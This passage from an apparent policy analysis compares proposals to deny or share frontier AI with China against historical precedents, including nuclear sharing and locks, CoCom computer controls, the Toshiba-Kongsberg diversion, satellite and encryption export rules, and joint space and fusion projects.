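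The order of the steps created a commitment problem, because either the Soviet Union had to open its mines and laboratories and trust the United States to disarm later, or the United States had to disarm and trust the Soviet Union to admit inspectors. Even under a fair schedule, only the Americans would have known how to make a bomb. Hatz cites one study that says the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and another that also blames secrecy, fears for national sovereignty and American domestic politics. Stalin may have wanted his own bomb on any terms, but the failure does not prove that a better offer would have failed too. It does suggest that the leader's rival will look closely at who has to give up what first. In a joint laboratory, that question would arise as soon as the two governments discussed where to put the chips.

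### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the Soviet and British nuclear tests, the United States had fewer secrets to protect. President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in a speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. Hecker says Eisenhower feared that nuclear power would otherwise spread without rules, and that weapons would follow. The Soviet Union was suspicious at first but soon started its own version. Thousands of scientists exchanged research at conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958. Mao Zedong dismissed the programme as imperialist propaganda.

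The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, grew out of Eisenhower's proposal. American officials also wanted the influence that came with being the main supplier. A National Security Council report that year argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards, much as Huang now argues that selling chips keeps other countries tied to American technology.

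The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this into a formal bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted permanent inspections. In return, they would receive help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries that had nuclear weapons promised to work towards disarmament. Wood and colleagues note that none of the original nuclear powers has disarmed and that the promised help has been disappointing. Many governments that oppose nuclear weapons have come to see the arrangement as unfair.

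The bargain has nevertheless lasted for more than fifty years, and nearly every country has joined. How much the promise of help contributed is uncertain. *ISSF Forum 8* (H-Diplo/ISSF, 2015) argues that the usual account of the treaty as a trade is too simple, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, North Korea left, and China joined only in March 1992, more than 27 years after its first bomb test.

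The treaty is mostly evidence about sharing with countries that are far behind. It did not end the race between the two leaders, who built tens of thousands of warheads. Stafford and Trager use it as the model for their bargain between an AI leader and a laggard, but China is much closer to the United States in AI than Mexico or Sweden was in nuclear weapons. Help with nuclear fuel has also usually gone to friends, and Wood and colleagues observed in 2008 that no country had yet supplied an enemy.

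### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

India's reactor is one case of peaceful technology ending up in a weapons programme. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines whether this was typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

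Cause and effect might run the other way, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to sign such agreements. Four scholars challenged Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal that published his article (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, has linked weapons programmes to a narrower kind of help, the sharing of bomb designs and the technology for making bomb material.

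Miller asked whether countries that build power reactors go on to seek nuclear weapons. He counted each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation.

| Country's nuclear energy programme | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
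| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The last two rows make nuclear energy look bad mostly because countries with reactors are richer and more industrial. With those differences taken into account, a country with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of starting to seek a bomb, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Having heavy industry multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that sought a bomb, four of the nine with an energy programme got one, compared with three of the eight without.

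The percentages imply only about fifteen new weapons programmes in the whole period, just one of them in a country with a running power reactor. Miller acknowledges that his tests might miss a real effect. His result is a good reason to doubt that power reactors greatly increase the risk, but it does not rule out a modest increase.

Miller suggests that a nuclear energy programme could make a country less likely to build nuclear weapons in two ways, even as it adds to the country's skills. Foreign suppliers and inspectors watch the programme closely, so a secret weapons programme is easier to discover. A country with reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

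The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Many of Fuhrmann's agreements never led to a power reactor, and they include the training and research reactors that Miller leaves out. India got its plutonium from a research reactor. Together the studies suggest that teaching a country the science helps it build weapons, while a continuing need for foreign fuel gives it a reason not to. In AI, cloud access is like the fuel because its owner can end it, and methods are like the training because nobody can take them back.

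### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Reagan announced in 1983 that the United States would try to build a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders feared that a country behind a working shield could attack without suffering retaliation. When Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, he offered to share the system once it was ready, so that neither country would need to fear the other's shield.

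Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously. He pointed out that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, automated machine tools or dairy machinery, and said that sharing SDI would take a second American revolution. He wanted to limit SDI testing to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement, although the two men had come close to agreeing on very large cuts in nuclear weapons.

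Reagan seems to have meant his promise to share the system. But the system did not exist, and a later president would have had to hand it over, against the advice of the armed forces and probably the wishes of Congress. Gorbachev judged the promise by how the United States treated less important technology, which was the best evidence he had.

If Washington promised to share superintelligence while restricting the chips and machines needed to build ordinary AI, China could make the same reply. A promise alone would be unlikely to persuade China, so a president who wanted to be believed would have to start by sharing something real. Strict chip controls would make that first step more noticeable, so denial does not rule out a credible offer.

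### Why some nuclear locks could be shared and others could not

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It makes an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion less likely, which also benefits the owner's enemies. Ding (2024) asks in *Keep your enemies safer* why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and not with others. Ding also doubts that a short lead in AI will matter much.

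| Country and period | Technology | Contact between the two sides' engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple locks | Very little | The United States passed on the idea |
| China, 1990–1999 | More complex locks | Limited | The United States did not share them |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | More complex locks | Very little | The United States did not share them |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security systems | Years of joint work | The two countries shared methods |

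The first American locks were simple enough that John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, could describe the principle in a public speech in December 1962. American officials wanted the Soviet government to hear about it. Once Soviet engineers knew that such locks worked and why the Americans wanted them, they could design their own without an American circuit diagram.

Later locks were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep into the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them, and some disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. Such a lock has to fit a particular bomb, so to help another country install one, American engineers would have to learn how its warhead worked, and they might reveal a good deal about their own. Engineers also learn much of the skill by doing and rarely write it down. Hatz summarises Ding as concluding that complex safety technology requires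 strong technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

American and Russian weapons scientists had time to build that trust. Their laboratory directors began visiting each other in 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. Over the following years, their engineers worked together on guarding, storing and tracking nuclear weapons and materials.

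The United States had less earlier cooperation to build on with China. Hecker describes friendly contacts that began in the 1970s. Harold Agnew, who had hosted Chinese scientists while director of Los Alamos, later became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site and brought back rock samples for his former colleagues to analyse. But American and Chinese laboratories began working together regularly only in the 1990s, and this work collapsed around 1999, when Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. American officials had worried that sharing advanced locks for nuclear weapons would reveal too much about American weapons.

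Pakistan also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable its bombs. After September 11, 2001, the United States paid for other nuclear security help, such as equipment and training, but did not hand over the locks.

Four cases are too few to show that contact between engineers made the difference. Russia in the 1990s was also poor, fairly friendly and full of badly guarded nuclear material, which gave Washington an unusually strong reason to help. Relations with China were worsening by the end of the decade. Still, the United States shared the simple lock in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, which fits Ding's explanation better than a political one. The two enemies could exchange the idea without either showing the other how its weapons worked.

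Hecker believes wider cooperation did make China safer. He credits it with helping China develop a modern system for regulating nuclear power and better protect its nuclear materials. He took part in this work, so he may be inclined to value it highly. He also reports that China is moving towards a nuclear arsenal close to those of Russia and the United States. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* presents the same history as a warning, because China's nuclear industry grew in large part by systematically acquiring foreign technology.

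Safety-only sharing in AI would probably divide in much the same way. A government can explain an incident-reporting rule in a public document. But a method for monitoring a frontier model's internals may work only if engineers from both countries can examine the model, which would require the long contact that American and Chinese weapons scientists never had.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

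Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the comparison fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also instructive. The main differences between the two technologies affect denial and sharing in different ways.

Inspectors can count nuclear material, and a country that uses some has less left. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Model weights can be copied without using anything up, and the copy is small. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A spy who steals the weights also takes much more than Klaus Fuchs did. The Soviet Union still needed years to make plutonium after it learned the bomb's design from him, but a thief with enough chips could run a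 stolen model at once.

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium, because they are physical, scarce and hard to make. This is why Belfield and O'Keefe build their plans around chips. But AI has no threshold like the minimum amount of material needed for a bomb. And because algorithms improve, a limit on chips that seems safe one year may be far too high a few years later.

Ownership is different too. Governments owned the bomb and most of the plants that made it, so when the Acheson-Lilienthal committee proposed giving dangerous activities to an international authority, it was offering the government's own property. The leading AI models belong to private companies, and private companies design the chips. They must consider their investors, customers and competitors, which makes a joint laboratory harder to set up. Private ownership also complicates denial, because sellers lobby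 against controls. Miller cites research suggesting that nuclear suppliers lowered their standards when they competed for customers. Nvidia has few serious rivals abroad, so this is less of a danger for the best chips than it was for reactors.

AI companies can make sharing easier in one respect, because they can publish a safety method without waiting for two governments to reach an agreement. Los Alamos could not have published the details of its nuclear weapon locks.

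The most important difference is that AI has thousands of uses, while a nuclear weapon has one. Most countries could give up the bomb and still have hospitals, factories and even nuclear power. Inspectors could also measure the line between peaceful and military use, since most power reactors run on uranium enriched far too little for a bomb. With AI, the model that writes a company's software may also be able to attack a power grid, and no physical measurement separates the two uses. A promise to share only the peaceful uses of AI would therefore be much harder to keep than the similar promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

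The nuclear arms race also reached a point at which both superpowers could safely stop. Once each could destroy the other, being somewhat behind no longer mattered much, and they began to negotiate limits. If Fearon is right about deterrence, the United States and China already have that protection against the worst outcome. But a government competing for markets and influence might never consider its AI good enough, and would have less reason to accept second place than the Soviet Union had once it could retaliate.

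## What computers, satellites, encryption and space show

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the Cold War effort to keep advanced computers from the Soviet bloc. Unlike nuclear weapons, computers had thousands of civilian uses, and private companies were keen to sell them.

### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which operated from 1950 to 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal body with no treaty and no power to punish its members. At first, American aid kept the members cooperating. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than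 the aid.

CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use industrial goods, and most disputes were about the industrial goods. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive ones unless every member approved an exception, which they usually did. In 1977 CoCom refused only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. But American companies made almost 40% of the requests, probably because they led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

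Washington sometimes made concessions to keep its allies' support. Britain wanted to sell computers to the East, so the United States let it export slower machines while strictly controlling faster ones, according to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*.

### How far Soviet computing fell behind

The Soviet Union built computers early but then fell far behind in production. According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), it had a working stored-program computer in 1951, two years after Britain and one year after the United States. IBM built over 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its successor in about fifteen years.

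Estimates of the Soviet lag in computer quality grew over time. Time magazine reported a lag of three to ten years when Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviet Union. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* later put it at five to ten years or more, and *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) cites 1985 estimates of ten to fifteen. These are expert guesses that did not all measure the same thing, but even the shortest is several times China's current lag in AI models.

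### The decision to copy IBM

In the 1960s Soviet planners wanted a family of computers that could all run the same programs, so that a factory could move to a larger machine without rewriting its software. Their own attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program, and Goodman doubts that the Soviets built more than 1,000. IBM launched a similar family, the System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

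On December 30, 1967, the Soviet leadership ordered a large expansion of computer production and allowed for buying Western technology to achieve it. The Soviet Union and its allies then chose to copy IBM's System/360, in a programme called Ryad. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis, describes how some leading Soviet engineers objected. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister, warned that the design was already out of date and resigned in 1970.

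The main attraction was IBM's software, which had cost the company and its customers billions of dollars to write. Goodman saw no effective way to keep it from the Soviet bloc. Several East European countries had legally bought System/360 computers, which came with the software and the chance to join IBM's user group.

The hardware took longer. Engineers designed their own machines to run the same programs as IBM's, rather than copying IBM's circuits. Ryad computers went into production in about 1972, seven years after IBM's. The next generation imitated IBM's System/370, and Goodman expected its production to start between 1979 and 1982, nine to twelve years after IBM announced the original in 1970.

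Cappiello thinks Moscow decided to copy partly because the West had loosened its controls. A few months earlier, the United States had begun to allow licences for simple computer production lines in Eastern Europe, and the Soviet government could hope for more. If she is right, this is the best historical support for Huang's argument that selling technology to a rival keeps it dependent. But her evidence is mostly the timing, and Moscow already had a good reason to copy a design that worked, because the Ural machines had failed. Beijing has also done the opposite of Moscow, turning away imports to protect its own chip designers.

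### The Toshiba-Kongsberg diversion

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules was the sale of high-precision milling machines to the Soviet Union. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the Soviets acquired several from Toshiba Machine of Japan in late 1983 and early 1984, with computer controls supplied by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Soviet factories used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made submarines and warships much harder for the United States to track.

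The sellers shipped the goods directly instead of through another country. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Japanese officials recorded the machines as an older, unrestricted model, and Norwegian officials recorded the machines' controls as spare parts for a civilian plant. In 1988 Congress passed a law barring companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years.

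Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the milling machines arrived, so the diversion does not explain all of the improvement. But milling machines, like lithography machines, stay useful much longer than smuggled computers or chips.

### What the controls caused and what Soviet planning caused

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from getting key technologies, while Galeev and Sastry write that it worked for all practical purposes. Both can be right, because the Soviet Union obtained much Western technology and still fell behind. Between 1976 and 1980, its agents and buyers met more than 3,500 specific requests from Soviet industry, and about 70% of what they acquired was under export control. Yet the National Academies found that the United States led in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986.

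Much of the lag came from the Soviet system itself. Goodman explains that planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, so managers neglected printers, storage and repairs. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. One institute in Uzbekistan kept its computer in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated, and used it three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen. Managers who relied on unofficial deals to meet their targets also had reason to fear computer records. Soviet agencies bid against each other for Western machines. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

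The same happened with other imported technology. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), reports that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand. The article finds little hard evidence on how well export controls worked. CIA analysts were generally sceptical, because the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes inside its own bloc. The best indirect evidence that the controls worked is that Moscow lobbied hard against them.

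The timing also suggests that Soviet choices mattered more. Goodman thinks the armed forces could have had better, transistor-based computers before 1964 if they had pressed for them, since knowledge of transistors was widespread by then. Estimates of the gap also kept growing after CoCom began approving far more exceptions. This is weaker evidence, because the sales were still small. All the exceptions approved in 1977 were worth about as much as sixteen of the $13 million computers that Washington refused to sell.

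So the controls probably added to a lag that would have been large anyway, and they had the most effect where a good copy needed precise manufacturing as well as a design. This makes CoCom a poor guide to what denial will do to China. Chinese companies sell technology all over the world, have customers who complain, and have hired specialists from ASML and TSMC. Soviet planning caused most of the Soviet lag, while the chip controls would have to create a gap by themselves. On the other hand, far fewer companies supply frontier chips than supplied computers under CoCom. Goodman counted about a dozen large computer makers besides IBM, in the United States, Western Europe and Japan.

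### American satellites after 1999

Critics of denial often cite what happened to American satellite makers. In the 1990s American companies launched some satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After reports that two of the companies, Loral and Hughes, had given China useful advice while investigating failed launches, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. The change took effect in March 1999 and applied to sales to allies as well as China.

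American companies then lost market share. By most industry figures, they had 60 to 80% of world satellite manufacturing in the late 1990s, depending on what is counted, and 40 to 50% by the middle or end of the next decade. The European company Thales Alenia Space advertised a satellite without restricted American parts, and China launched one in 2007.

The controls were only one cause. American sales in the late 1990s were unusually high because of Iridium and Globalstar, two large satellite phone networks. Both networks went bankrupt, orders collapsed with the telecommunications slump after 2000, and European makers had merged into stronger competitors. Loral was again one of the best-selling makers of large communications satellites several years before the government relaxed the rules in 2014. American firms clearly lost some sales because of the controls, especially among customers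 who wanted Chinese launches or disliked the paperwork, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

European companies could already build good satellites, so buyers had an alternative to American ones. But no company outside the United States sells an equal substitute for Nvidia's best chips. The satellite rules also burdened allied customers, so they were more like the abandoned Diffusion Rule than like controls aimed at China alone.

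### Why encryption escaped

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export encryption software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits (ones and zeros). A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student tried enough of them to find the right one in about eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, takes about 3 × 10²⁶ (2⁸⁸) times as long to break.

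Encryption software stronger than US export rules allowed still spread overseas. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Volunteers exported a later version legally by printing its code in books, which the rules did not cover, and scanning the pages in Europe. The mathematics was in published journals, and any home computer could run the programs. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, under pressure from companies that were losing customers.

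AI models are also software, but a company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model from users, which nobody could do with PGP. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries.

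Once a model's weights are public, the model is as hard to recall as PGP was, but running it still requires good hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 H200s.

### China's exclusion from American space projects

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China without special permission, a rule known as the Wolf Amendment. China had shown interest in the International Space Station but never became a partner. It launched the first part of its own permanent station, Tiangong, in 2021 and finished the basic structure in 2022.

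China planned its space station before the 2011 amendment, so the exclusion did not prompt the project. It approved a crewed space programme in 1992 with a station as the final stage, and approved Tiangong itself in 2010. Earlier American reluctance may have strengthened China's resolve, and the amendment removed any chance that China would accept a share in another country's station instead. At most, the exclusion confirmed an existing plan. China's push for home-made chips also began before the 2022 controls, though its chip industry depended much more on foreign suppliers than its space programme did.

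Europe's rockets are a better example of denial creating a competitor. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. European governments then paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later won about half the world's commercial launches. France had already wanted an independent rocket, but the American condition helped it persuade its partners to pay for one.

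### Rivals who built together

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. The two countries shared what they needed to join the ships safely, including a common docking design, radio procedures and details of each cabin's air. They did not share their rockets or guidance systems. The United States had already won the race to the moon, so neither side could gain a decisive advantage from the flight. Plans for further joint missions were dropped as relations worsened at the end of the decade.

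The United States invited Russia to join the International Space Station in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for countries that wanted missiles. Each partner built and owns its own sections, and the agreement lets partners protect sensitive technical data. They share power, supplies and crews. Russia provides much of the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit, and the United States provides most of the electricity. This dependence helped the partnership survive Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But it also meant NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft for nine years after it retired the space shuttle in 2011.

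ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is the closest of these projects to joint development. The United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea signed the agreement in 2006. Members supply most of their contributions as parts, so that each gains manufacturing experience, and they all have rights to the knowledge the project produces. They withhold weapons research and much of their companies' know-how. Splitting the work has made ITER slow. The partners argued for about a year and a half over where to build it, and under the schedule announced in 2024, research will start in 2034 instead of 2016, the date they first planned. Rivals can tolerate such delays because a fusion reactor is decades from commercial use and gives nobody military dominance. The joint AI laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose could not work with such delays, because it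 has to stay in the lead.

Through INTELSAT, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites, the United States shared technology with countries behind it. American and British engineers taught other members how to build ground stations, and members shared the profits. The United States kept control of the launches, since a rocket that can carry a satellite can also carry a warhead. It was years ahead in this technology, so it could set most of the terms. The Soviet Union stayed out for most of the Cold War and founded a competing network. The satellites were useful to armed forces, but they were unlikely to decide the contest between the superpowers.

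In Apollo-Soyuz and the International Space Station, the partners agreed on how their equipment would connect and kept most of their designs to themselves. This approach suits an AI incident hotline or a common reporting format. It would not be enough for a joint laboratory, where researchers from both countries would work on the same model. The partners in these space projects also did not have to fear that another partner would use the shared technology to dominate them.

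### How chips and models compare

Controls work best when there are few suppliers and the product is hard to copy. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, gives the small number of suppliers as a reason trade rules still matter for nuclear equipment. Frontier chips meet both conditions better than any other case in the table. Rapid technical change also makes controls more effective, because a chip that gets past them is soon outdated.

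AI models are much closer to encryption. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind the best models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but anyone can copy a model once its weights have been released or leaked. Fast progress makes an old copy less valuable, but that copy may still be dangerous.

| Case | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Speed of change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
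| Computers for the Soviet bloc | About a dozen large firms | Software easy, hardware hard | Fast | The lag grew, largely because of Soviet planning |
| Submarine propeller machines | Few | Hard | Slow | One diversion had lasting military effects |
| American satellites after 1999 | Several, including European firms | Hard | Moderate | American firms lost sales, but how many is disputed |
| Encryption software | Hundreds of products in 35 other countries | Very easy | Slow | The controls failed |
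| Space station technology withheld from China | Few | Hard | Slow | China built the station it had already planned |
| Apollo-Soyuz | Two countries | Hard | Slow | The flight succeeded, then cooperation lapsed |
| International Space Station | A few partners | Hard | Slow | Cooperation survived a severe political crisis |
| ITER | Seven members | Hard | Slow | Cooperation lasted, but the reactor is far behind schedule |
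| INTELSAT | Mainly the United States at first | Ground stations easy, rockets hard | Moderate | The network spread worldwide, and Europe built its own rockets |
| **Frontier chips** | One to three firms at the narrowest stages | Very hard | Fast | China's own chips are far behind, but smuggling and rental narrow the gap |
| **AI models** | A few leading firms in two countries | Very easy with the weights, partial through distillation | Very fast | The best Chinese models are months behind |
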